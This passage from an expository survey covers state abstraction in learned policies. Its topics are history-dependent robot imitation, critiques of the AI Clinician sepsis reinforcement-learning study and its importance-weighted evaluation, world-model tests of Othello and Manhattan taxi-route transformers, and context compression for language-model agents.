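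On four real-robot tasks that require memory, policies without history succeeded 15 per cent of the time on average. Adding 16 past observations without the new training target brought success close to zero on three of the four tasks. With the new target, average success was 70 per cent. The policies without history tended to replace the wrong object or miscount scoops, while those with history but not the new target failed at grasping and placing.

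Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, argue that plain history is less responsible for failures than earlier work suggested. They trained nearly 200 policies with different tasks, network designs and amounts of data. The transformer design that Torne and colleagues had used failed badly with long histories, but a different design often worked well without any special training target. In one real-robot task, a policy with a history of 92 steps learned from 100 demonstrations to reliably scoop marshmallows exactly twice and then press a button.

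Long histories lowered success on some tasks when data were scarce. In one task, the robot pushed a block to the centre and then had to return it to the side it came from. Policies with long histories often failed to push the block properly, but those that managed it usually remembered the right side. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that overfitting leads the robot into situations unlike its training data. When data were scarce, training one policy on histories of varying length improved success by a factor of 1.25 to 2, depending on the task. They say that nobody has rigorously established how far causal confusion explains the failures of diffusion policies.

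Other groups doubt that more data is a practical answer. *Workspace Models* (2026) calls using plain history infeasible because robot demonstrations are usually limited. *BPP* (2026) warns that policies can learn irrelevant patterns across time steps even without copying actions, and gives the policy only selected key frames. In *WorldToken* (2026), cutting the history from ten steps to one or two after training lowered the success of all 50 policies tested. Policies trained with short histories recovered much of the loss, so some of the dependence on history came from training rather than the task.

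More data cannot help when copying solves the training problem exactly. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a case where part of the target already appears in the input, so a network can reproduce that part perfectly by copying it. The paper also notes that researchers disagree about whether to call such failures causal confusion or covariate shift, the drift away from the situations in the demonstrations. It finds that each form of failure has needed its own fix, and that no fix has been shown to work on another form.

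The general remedy is DAgger, which lets the learner act and asks the expert what to do in the situations it reaches. This collects data under the learner's own policy, where copying the last action no longer predicts what the expert would do. DAgger can require a lot of the expert's time. In Wen and colleagues' Walker2d task, the learner earned a reward of 701 with 100 queries and 2,170 with 1,000, close to the expert's 2,428.

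## Sepsis treatment from 750 patient states

DAgger requires the learner to act. A hospital cannot let an untested policy treat patients just to collect data, so researchers train treatment policies on records of what doctors did, and usually evaluate them on such records too. Both the policy and the estimate of its value can then depend on the state abstraction.

Sepsis is a severe infection that causes life-threatening organ dysfunction. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by constricting blood vessels. The best doses are uncertain, and practice varies widely.

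### The AI Clinician

The best-known learned policy for these doses is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They developed it on 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, a database from a Boston teaching hospital, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units.

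The study divided up to 72 hours of each patient's records into four-hour steps. Each step had 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results, demographics and treatment received. K-means clustering assigned each step to one of 750 patient states. An action combined the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose given during the step. Each amount could be zero or fall in one of four ranges, giving 25 possible actions. The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death, with a discount factor of 0.99.

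Komorowski and colleagues counted how often each action led from one state to another, left out transitions seen fewer than five times, and solved the resulting decision process for the best policy. On the second database, this policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and recommended vasopressors 30 per cent of the time, compared with the doctors' 17 per cent. Its median estimated value was 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors.

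Without discounting, a value of 84.5 means that about 8 per cent of patients die. With discounting over a stay of 13 steps, a patient certain to survive has a value of only about 88, so 84.5 means that about 2 per cent die. The actual hospital death rate for these patients was 16.4 per cent. Such a large improvement from adjusting two treatments is a reason to examine the estimate closely.

### What the compression can merge

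| Step | What it keeps | What it can merge |
|---|---|---|
| Four-hour summaries | Averages, such as heart rate, and totals, such as urine output | A brief collapse and a steady reading |
| Filling gaps | The last measurement for a limited time, then values from similar patients | A new measurement and an old or estimated one |
| Clustering | The nearest of 750 typical patients | Patients who are improving and patients who are getting worse |
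| Dose ranges | One of 25 combinations | Different doses in the same range, such as all fluid volumes above 530 ml |

Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure is 80, 50, 75 and 75 mm Hg in four successive hours. Anything below 65 is dangerously low, so a doctor gives a vasopressor in the second hour and the pressure recovers. The four-hour average is 70, so the record shows a vasopressor given to someone with normal pressure. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) warn in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that a policy could learn from such records to give vasopressors to patients whose pressure is not low.

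The states can also lose trends, because the clustering uses only the current step. Two patients with a blood pressure of 66 can be assigned to the same state even if one's pressure has risen from 55 since the previous step and the other's has fallen from 80. The 48 variables include fluid balance, which carries some information about past treatment but not about its timing. Clustering also weighs all the variables together, so a large difference in one of them can have little effect on which state a patient is assigned to.

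It is hard to tell which mergers do harm in sepsis because nobody knows the best treatment for each patient, whereas in chess the rules determine whether two merged histories differ in value. Komorowski and colleagues checked that patients left each state at a roughly constant rate, as a Markov model implies. This tests whether the time already spent in a state matters, but not whether how the patient got there does.

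### Estimating a policy's value from doctors' decisions

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would do from data gathered under another. The AI Clinician's evaluation used importance weighting, which counts patients more heavily if their treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. A patient's weight is a product over all the steps of the stay,

w = ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_doctors(aₜ | sₜ),

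and the estimate is the weighted average of the patients' returns, Σ wG / Σ w.

In an invented example, 200 patients each need one treatment decision. Half are severely ill, and treatment lowers their death rate from 60 to 40 per cent. The other half are mildly ill, and treatment makes no difference to them. Doctors treat most of the severe cases and few of the mild ones.

| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
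|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 90 | 36 | 10 | 6 |
| Mild | 10 | 1 | 90 | 9 |
| Merged into one state | 100 | 37 | 100 | 15 |

If φ merges the two groups, treated patients appear to die more than twice as often as untreated ones, so the learned policy treats no one. An evaluator that uses the same merged state also favours this policy. Doctors left half of the merged group untreated, so each untreated patient gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and each treated patient gets a weight of 0. The estimated death rate is 15 per cent, well below the doctors' 26 per cent, but 35 per cent of patients would actually die if nobody received treatment.

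If the evaluator uses severity, although the policy still cannot, the estimate changes. Doctors left 10 per cent of severe cases and 90 per cent of mild ones untreated, so the weights are 10 and 1.11. The estimate becomes (10 × 6 + 1.11 × 9)/200, or 35 per cent, which is correct. An evaluator can therefore expose the policy's mistake by using a richer state than the policy does.

The AI Clinician's evaluation used the same kind of clusters as the policy. Even in the second database, Komorowski and colleagues assigned patients to the clusters they had built from the first. That test could show whether the policy's advantage carried over to other hospitals, but not whether the clusters left out information that had guided the doctors' decisions.

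In one check, they kept the policy fixed and estimated the doctors' behaviour from 500 different clusterings. The lower confidence bound for the policy exceeded the upper bound for the doctors in 66.4 per cent of cases. But all 500 clusterings used the same variables and four-hour steps, so the check could not reveal information that those variables and steps left out.

### How few patients carry the estimate

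Importance weighting works poorly for long stays because it multiplies the weights from every step. If doctors choose the policy's action half the time, only one patient in 8,192 receives the recommended treatment for 13 steps in a row.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured this effect with a policy much like the AI Clinician, also built on 750 clusters of MIMIC-III data. (Three of the AI Clinician's designers were co-authors.) Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

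Komorowski and colleagues avoided zero weights by letting their policy take other actions 1 per cent of the time. If the policy spreads that 1 per cent evenly over the other 24 actions, each disagreement with the clinician still cuts a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400, other things being equal. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a better measure of how many patients influence the estimate. If one patient has a weight of 100 and 99 others have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 4.

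In one of Gottesman and colleagues' comparisons, a policy of never treating anyone came out best. Its estimate used only patients who had received neither treatment, and they were less ill to begin with. This error can also occur without merged states. If the state in the invented example included severity but doctors had treated all 100 severe cases, there would be no untreated severe patients to reweight. The estimated death rate for never treating would then be 10 per cent, the rate among the mild cases.

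Gottesman and colleagues also tested how much the learned policy depends on the clusters. They repeatedly grouped patients into 100 clusters from different random starting points, and the resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26 per cent of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14 per cent, while choosing among 25 actions at random would give 4 per cent. Aliasing may not be the only cause of the disagreement, because small samples can also change which of several similar actions ranks first. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* reports that learned sepsis policies change with the input variables, step length and reward, and even with the random seed, although changing the seed does not alter the patient data.

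Other evidence for the AI Clinician was that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses had been close to its recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for a random policy and for one that never treats. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so a policy that usually recommends small doses will appear to match the doses survivors received.

### A re-analysis and the reply

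Jeter and colleagues built their own version of the AI Clinician from 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors. About 40 per cent of them died. The best learned policy had an estimated value of 40, compared with 15 to 20 for the doctors. But when Jeter and colleagues looked at one patient's treatment, they found that the policy recommended nothing during several hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

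They blamed the state, the evaluation method and a reward that ignored short-term goals such as blood pressure. They used one-hour steps, so four-hour averaging cannot explain what happened to this patient.

Komorowski and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They objected that one patient treated by a different model, trained on a different group, is not evidence about the AI Clinician. They also objected that including only patients who received both treatments removes one of the hardest decisions, whether to start a treatment. They defended the survival reward by citing trials in which improving short-term measurements made long-term survival worse. They accepted that a four-hour time step is "quite coarse", but called it a compromise between available data and the ability to follow rapid changes.

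Jeter and colleagues had also noted that, in the original paper, a zero-drug policy often scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues answered that this policy's score was estimated only from the healthiest patients, and that their own policy was very different because it gave more vasopressors than the doctors had. The higher vasopressor use shows that their policy had not simply learned to withhold drugs, but it does not establish that the patients used to estimate its score were typical.

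The reply also reports that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 per cent of patients had received the recommended action, so the policy mostly chose known treatments. That may be enough to assess a single decision, but if 5 per cent of patients matched the policy at each step, only one in 8,000 would match it for three steps in a row.

The other evidence is a simulation of the doctors' policy, which predicted a mortality of 22.47 per cent when the actual figure was 22.5. This agreement is a weak test of the states, because a model built by counting transitions reproduces the average mortality of its own data however crude its states are, provided the simulated patients start in the same states as the real ones. Suppose 100 patients spend 1,400 steps in hospital and 20 of them die. A model with a single state would be useless for choosing treatments, but it would give each step a 20/1,400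 chance of death and an 80/1,400 chance of discharge, and so correctly predict 20 per cent mortality and an average stay of 14 steps.

### Telling the causes apart

A policy that undertreats very sick patients may have a bad state representation, but several other faults can cause the same behaviour.

| Possible cause | How it leads to undertreatment | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
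| Merged states | The records contain severity, but φ drops it | Restore severity in the policy and the evaluator |
| Unrecorded confounding | Doctors respond to something that nobody records | Ask clinicians what guides their decisions, or randomise treatment |
| Reward | Training ignores an outcome that matters | Change the reward and keep the same states |
| Small samples | Few or no comparable patients went untreated | Check the effective sample size and which patients carry the weight |

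Confounding means that something influences both the treatment and the outcome, as severity does in the invented example. A better φ can correct for severity if the records contain it. But if doctors judge severity at the bedside and never write it down, no change to φ can fix the misleading death rates. Gottesman and colleagues stress that researchers cannot verify through statistics alone that the data include every confounder.

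A limited set of actions can also distort a policy. When Gottesman and colleagues trained a policy that could only decide whether to put patients on a ventilator, it used ventilation too often. It had learned to identify patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only treatment it could choose. The overuse disappeared once fluids and vasopressors were available.

### Encoders with and without history

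Killian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, compared an autoencoder that leaves out a patient's history with neural networks that encode it. They trained seven encoders on 19,418 MIMIC-III patients to predict the next set of measurements, then trained a treatment policy on each encoder's output. They estimated the policies' values by importance weighting on held-out patients.

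| Encoder | Uses history | Prediction error | Estimated value of its policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | No | 0.480 | Baseline |
| Neural CDE | Yes | 0.489 | Far above baseline |
| Approximate information state | Yes | 0.468 | Above baseline |
| Basic recurrent network | Yes | 0.466 | Above baseline |
| ODE-RNN | Yes | 0.470 | Below baseline |
| Decoupled dynamics | Yes | 0.465 | Below baseline |
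| Signature transform | Yes | 0.586 | Below baseline |

Three of the six encoders with history beat the baseline. The best policy came from the neural CDE, which models the patient's condition as changing smoothly between measurements, although it predicted those measurements slightly worse than the autoencoder. The encoder with the most accurate predictions produced a policy worse than the baseline. History can evidently help, but prediction error is a poor guide to which encoder will produce a good policy. Importance weighting is also an uncertain way to rank the encoders.

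In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours for the same patients. Their encoder summarised each patient's earlier measurements and treatments. They paired each state with the treatment given in the next time step, so a blood pressure reading could not reflect the effect of a drug that the policy had yet to choose.

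One- and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results when training used a fixed estimate of the doctors' behaviour, but the ranking changed under another training method. Shorter steps make evaluation harder because an 80-hour record contains 80 decisions at one-hour steps but only 20 at four-hour steps. Sun and Tang had to cap the importance weights to make the estimates comparable. They also estimated the doctors' behaviour from the encoder's output, so anything the encoder left out was missing from the evaluation too.

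### When an abstraction is safe for evaluation

An abstraction may be good enough for choosing actions but not for evaluating them. In the invented example, treating is a best action for both severe and mild cases, so a policy that sees only the merged state can still be optimal, but the evaluation on that state is wrong.

Hao, Su and colleagues (2024) prove in *Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States* that, with unlimited data, several evaluation methods remain correct on a compressed state that meets certain conditions. The compressed state can keep everything that predicts rewards and the next compressed state. Another option works backwards in time, keeping everything that predicts the recorded decisions or reflects the previous compressed state and action. In both cases, the compressed state must also determine what the new policy would do.

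For a single decision, the forward condition lets φ drop variables that affect only the choice of treatment, and the backward condition lets it drop variables that affect only the outcome. Neither lets it drop severity, which affects both treatment and outcome. Hao and colleagues alternate the two methods to get a smaller state than either produces alone.

They tested this in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, after adding 292 irrelevant variables to the original eight. Evaluation on all 300 variables had the largest errors, and their method had the smallest in most cases. Compression can therefore improve an evaluation as well as worsen it. However, the theory assumes that the data contain the full state, which is doubtful for hospital records.

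### Newer policies and evidence from patients

Recent work has changed most parts of the AI Clinician's design. *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the clusters with an encoder of the patient's history. Khakharova, Sakizloglou and Lambers (2025) represent patient data as a graph in *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. They report that the approach has potential but that good representations are difficult to learn. *medR* (2026) redesigns the reward and tests it on 7,501 patients from a newer version of the Boston database, but still uses 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

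*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) presents a language-model policy whose action probabilities researchers can calculate exactly, as importance weighting requires. The model writes its explanation after the treatment is selected, so the explanation cannot influence the choice. Exact probabilities for the new policy remove one source of error, but an evaluator still has to estimate how the doctors made their decisions.

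Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for another sepsis treatment, glucocorticoids, using 24-hour steps, in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*. They validated it on a second database, which, as with the AI Clinician, held records of past patients.

These studies estimate what might have happened if doctors had made different decisions, and none of them shows that a learned sepsis policy has helped patients. Komorowski and colleagues called the AI Clinician a proof of concept that was far from ready for clinical use and said it needed prospective trials. A trial that randomly assigned patients to care with or without such a policy would measure its effect without relying on a compressed state or a model of the doctors' decisions.

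## Othello and taxi routes: sequence models that merge different positions

The AI Clinician's designers defined 750 patient states, so a critic can look up which patients share a state. Transformers, the neural networks behind modern language models, have no such predefined list. A transformer can use every earlier item in a sequence to predict the next one, so its input leaves out none of the history. It may still treat two different histories alike, and researchers have to run experiments to find out whether it does.

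Most transformers learn by predicting the next token, which is one item of a sequence, such as a word or a move. Training scores the network on how high a probability it gives to the token that comes next. This score is only a proxy for how well the network keeps track of the position.

### Looking for a board inside the network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A legal move must trap opposing discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on colours across the board, but a game record lists only the squares played, up to 60 of them.

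*Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned to continue such lists with legal moves without being given the rules or a board. It could do this by updating an internal record of the board after each move and then working out the legal moves from that record. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), earlier research supports this account, and a network trained on random games picks legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time.

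The researchers looked for the internal board by training probes, small separate models that predict the contents of each square from the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction. The probes recovered the board, and when the researchers edited the activations to match a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on that board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that these probes were nonlinear and might have computed the board themselves. But *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, also recovers the board if it labels discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board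 layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

Probes can show that the network's activations encode the board position, but not that its predictions differ between positions or are the same for two move sequences that reach the same position.

### Same continuations, same state

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, test the predictions directly in deterministic finite automata, which are worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, two histories lead to the same state of the smallest such automaton exactly when they allow all the same continuations, not just the same next moves.

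Suppose a game has two columns of three spaces each, and each legal move names a column that still has room. The histories "1, 2" and "2, 1" both leave two spaces in each column, so they lead to the same state. If a network allows the continuation "1, 1" after only one of these histories, it treats one state as two, which Vafa and colleagues call a compression error.

The histories "1, 1" and "1, 2" lead to different states. Either column is a legal next move after each history, but two more moves in the first column are legal only after "1, 2", because "1, 1" leaves just one space there. A network that allows both moves after either history makes a distinction error by merging the two states.

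Only merging is aliasing, since splitting a state loses no information.

A network can merge every state into one and still usually predict a legal next move. In a game with seven columns of 1,000 spaces each, a program that always gives every column the same probability predicts a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, although it keeps no record of the game.

Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as allowed if the network gives every token in it a probability above 1 per cent. They report three scores:

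- Compression precision is the share of same-state pairs for which they find no continuation that the network allows after one history but not after the other.
- Distinction recall uses pairs in different states. It is the share of continuations legal after only one of the two histories that the network also allows after only that one.
- Distinction precision is the share of the differences in the network's predictions that match real differences in what is legal.

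### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The main experiment used records of taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way street segments. Each training sequence consisted of an origin, a destination, a list of turns such as "north" or "south-east", and an end marker. The state is the current intersection together with the destination.

Vafa and colleagues built three sets of routes and trained a network on each. The first set had the shortest path for each ride (120 million tokens). The second had shortest paths after random changes to street lengths, to imitate traffic (1.7 billion tokens). The third had random walks through the streets (4.7 billion tokens). The network trained on the first set had 89 million parameters, and the other two networks had 1.5 billion each.

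Between 96 and 99 per cent of the routes for new pairs of origin and destination were valid. The network trained on shortest paths found the shortest path 97 per cent of the time.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection read by a probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
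| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first column is rounded, and no network was perfect. By these scores, the random-walk network splits states but hardly ever merges them. The other two appear to do both, but their low recall may have another cause. Training on shortest paths encourages a network to give a legal but roundabout turn a probability below 1 per cent, and the test counts that turn as forbidden even if the network has identified the intersection correctly.

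The compression test is also strict. It samples 30 continuations after one history, and a pair fails if any token in them has a probability below the threshold after the other history. If each continuation had an independent 2 per cent chance of failing, only about 55 per cent of pairs (0.98³⁰) would pass. When Vafa and colleagues lowered the threshold to one in a million, the random-walk network's compression precision rose to 0.99 but its distinction recall fell to 0.11, and no threshold they tried gave high scores on every measure.

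They next tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Their algorithm started with the real intersections and added a real street whenever a route used one. When a route took an illegal turn, the algorithm added the false street that let the rest of the route continue longest. Given 6,400 routes from the random-walk network, it produced a map with streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. As a control, the researchers inserted errors at the same rate into routes from the true map. The control map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random.

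They also forced detours by replacing some of the network's choices with random legal turns, always leaving a valid way to the destination. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Turns replaced | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

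A detour gives the network a history that no shortest path contains, much as the ice in the T-maze moved the agent off its usual route. The third network had been trained on random walks, which include such histories. Its success rate still fell to 51 per cent when the researchers replaced three-quarters of its turns with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability.

The same study tested two Othello networks, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. Both picked legal moves almost perfectly. The synthetic-game network scored 0.98 for compression precision and 1.00 for distinction recall, while the championship network scored 0.00 and 0.27. With 10 per cent of moves replaced at random, 97 per cent of the synthetic-game network's games remained legal, compared with 5 per cent of the championship network's. Strong players avoid most legal moves, so their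 games provide much less evidence about the rules.

### Boards grouped by their legal moves

A network might represent the full board but not use it when it learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* with an inductive bias probe. The probe examines how a trained network generalises from a few examples of a new task, whereas the earlier probes examined activations.

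They first trained networks on Othello moves. They then created a task by randomly labelling each board 0 or 1, giving every history that leads to the same board the same label. They fine-tuned each network (continued its training) on 100 labelled histories and recorded its predictions for other histories. They repeated this with 100 sets of random labels.

Two different boards should get the same label about half the time. If the fine-tuned networks give them the same prediction in 95 of the 100 runs, the original network is treating the boards as nearly equivalent. Before rescaling, the two measures are

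R-IB = P[m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)],
D-IB = 1 − P[m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)],

where m(x) is the prediction for history x and φ(x) is the board it leads to. R-IB measures whether the network treats the same board alike, and D-IB whether it tells different boards apart. After rescaling, a perfect network scores 1 on both.

The transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9 per cent of the time, but the model scored only 0.70 for R-IB and 0.62 for D-IB. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 for R-IB and 0.84 for D-IB, so learning the game had made the network more likely to merge different boards.

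To find out which boards the model merged, Vafa and colleagues calculated D-IB separately for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different legal moves.

| Network | D-IB, same legal moves | D-IB, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Basic recurrent network | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

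All five networks were more likely to merge boards that had the same legal moves. In another test, Mamba networks fine-tuned to predict the whole board often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on the predicted board frequently matched those on the real one.

The histories in the main probe were all reorderings of one ten-move opening, so a network could not succeed just by detecting that two lists contain the same moves. This also means the scores come from a narrow set of similar positions.

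### Whether the grouping is a mistake

Grouping boards by their legal moves is correct for the training task, since boards with the same legal moves require the same prediction when the games are random. These boards may require different predictions a few moves later, but a transformer can then work out the difference from the list of moves. A recurrent network has only its memory, so it could not recover a distinction the memory had dropped. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, argue that a transformer's ability to look back at earlier inputs removes the pressure to keep a compact record of everything it will need.

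As with the red and blue fruit, the grouping becomes a problem when the task changes, for instance if someone reuses the network to tell which colour has more discs. The 2025 study included this task, and its results suggest that the merging is far from complete. With full-size training sets, the transformer that had learned Othello moves identified the leading colour 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one trained from scratch. The D-IB score also rose from 0.36 with 10 labelled examples to 0.85 with 500. So the network's activations still contained differences between the boards, but it needed more data to use them, which is closer to a learning gap than to a policy-class gap.

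Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain how both sides could be right. They confirmed that linear probes read squares more accurately when those squares affect the next legal moves. They found that the training signal from predicting the next move encouraged the network to represent only those squares. Two weaker or indirect signals encouraged it to represent the other squares too, because later predictions draw on activations from earlier positions, and because the network uses the same parameters at every position, so what it learns for one carries over to others. The network therefore learns the whole board, but it represents squares less reliably when they don't affect the next move.

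### A correct map, misread

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, re-examined the random-walk taxi network and reached a different conclusion about its map. They averaged the activations for each intersection and used the averages to read the taxi's position on new rides. The reading was correct at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of intersections. A probe also predicted which intersection a legal turn would lead to, with 89 per cent accuracy at intersections left out of its training.

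They then replaced the signal for the taxi's true position in the activations with the signal for another intersection next to the destination. For 94 per cent of the intersections tested, the network chose the correct turn from the new position in more than half of the trials. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone because it shows that the network uses the position signal to choose its moves.

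Beckmann and colleagues attribute the illegal turns to errors in locating the taxi on this map. The network represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activation, so when the signal for the true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger. The signal was weakest when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Such situations made up 0.1 per cent of all situations in ordinary rides and 5.4 per cent in the map-drawing test, where they accounted for 57 per cent of the rides that left the real streets.

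The taxi network tends to represent intersections with the same legal turns similarly, just as Othello networks group boards with the same legal moves. This grouping is useful because, when the network mistakes one intersection for another, a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection is usually legal at the true one too. The network can then recover its position from its record of the previous few intersections.

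These findings also change what the compression score means. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of histories that led to the same state. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the compression test, they read the same, correct intersection after both histories. When they kept the histories fixed and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The test was mostly detecting errors later in the ride, so the network had not split the state where the two histories met.

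Strengthening the correct position signal throughout each ride raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and success on adversarial detours from 63 to 72 per cent. Many failures remained, so either the correction was imperfect or weak position signals don't explain all of the failures.

The defence does not extend to the two networks trained on shortest paths. The same method could reliably read only 13 per cent of intersections in one and 17 per cent in the other. The probes in the 2024 study read the position about 91 per cent of the time, so the result depends on the method, but Beckmann and colleagues agree that training on random walks produces a much better map.

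### Changing the training target

Teoh and colleagues train a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. They prove that a network that meets both training targets exactly has a Markov state. Beckmann and colleagues compared two taxi networks of equal size and found that adding self-prediction raised the accuracy of predicting where a turn leads from 82 to 95 per cent, but raised the compression score only from 0.52 to 0.56.

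Training a network to predict several tokens ahead also encourages it to merge histories that share a future, but it can merge histories that should stay separate. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) give an example with two training routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. A simple model trained to predict two steps ahead learns that C and D both lead to E, which strengthens a link from A to D that neither route contains. To discourage such shortcuts, Zhong and colleagues also train the network to match its predicted future states to the states it actually reaches. They report more legal routes and better compression on the taxi data.

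Giving a network less history can help. The 2025 study trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted positions almost perfectly. But when the researchers fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force, its answers implied a different, incorrect law in each of five samples. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that a transformer developed an internal representation of the force when it had continuous coordinates, noise added to its training inputs and a short window of recent positions. With a long window, it instead fitted an ellipse to all the earlier points.

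Their simulated suns all exerted the same pull, so two successive positions were enough to determine the next one. In the 2025 data the suns had different masses, so a window of two positions would merge planets around light and heavy suns. The network would need at least a third position to tell them apart.

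## Language-model agents that summarise their own history

The taxi and Othello networks received every earlier move. An agent built on a language model often cannot receive its whole history, because the history outgrows the context window, the largest number of tokens the model accepts as input. At each step, the model chooses an action, such as searching a mailbox or running a test, and software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that single runs of some recent benchmarks produce several hundred thousand tokens. The models they tested have windows of 400,000 to about a million tokens.

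Long inputs cause problems even when they fit in the model's context window. Without caching, the model reprocesses its whole input at every step, so an agent that adds 1,000 tokens per step processes about 5 million tokens over 100 steps and 20 million over 200. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) points out that models also make poor use of information in the middle of a long input. Keeping more history can therefore lower accuracy.

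### Ways to shorten a history

The agent's compressed state usually consists of standing instructions, some record of earlier work, and the latest steps in full. The common compression methods differ in how they record the earlier work.

| Method | What remains of earlier work | Histories it can merge |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Nothing | Those with the same recent steps |
| Masking | The agent's reasoning and actions, without old tool outputs | Those that differ only in what the tools returned |
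| Compaction | A written summary, usually by the same model | Those that differ only in what the summary omits |
| External notes | Files that the agent can reopen | Those that differ in something the agent never wrote down or does not reread |
| Retrieval | Stored passages that match a search | Those that differ in a passage the search misses |

Lindenbauer and colleagues compared masking with summarising on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. Masking kept the tool outputs from the last ten turns. Summarising condensed 21 turns at a time and left the last ten intact. The table gives the share of problems solved and the average cost per attempt.

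| Model | Full history | Masking | Summarising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

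Shortening the history cut costs by about half in most cases. Success rates rose in three of the five set-ups, but none of the rises was statistically significant. Both falls in the last row were significant. Salle and colleagues cite a larger benefit reported by Anthropic, whose agent performed 29 per cent better on an internal search test when old tool results were cleared.

Masking works well on software tasks partly because tool outputs make up about 84 per cent of the tokens in an average turn, and an agent that needs an old output can often reopen the file. Summarising requires an extra call to a model. A hybrid of the two methods cost 7 per cent less than masking alone and 11 per cent less than summarising alone.

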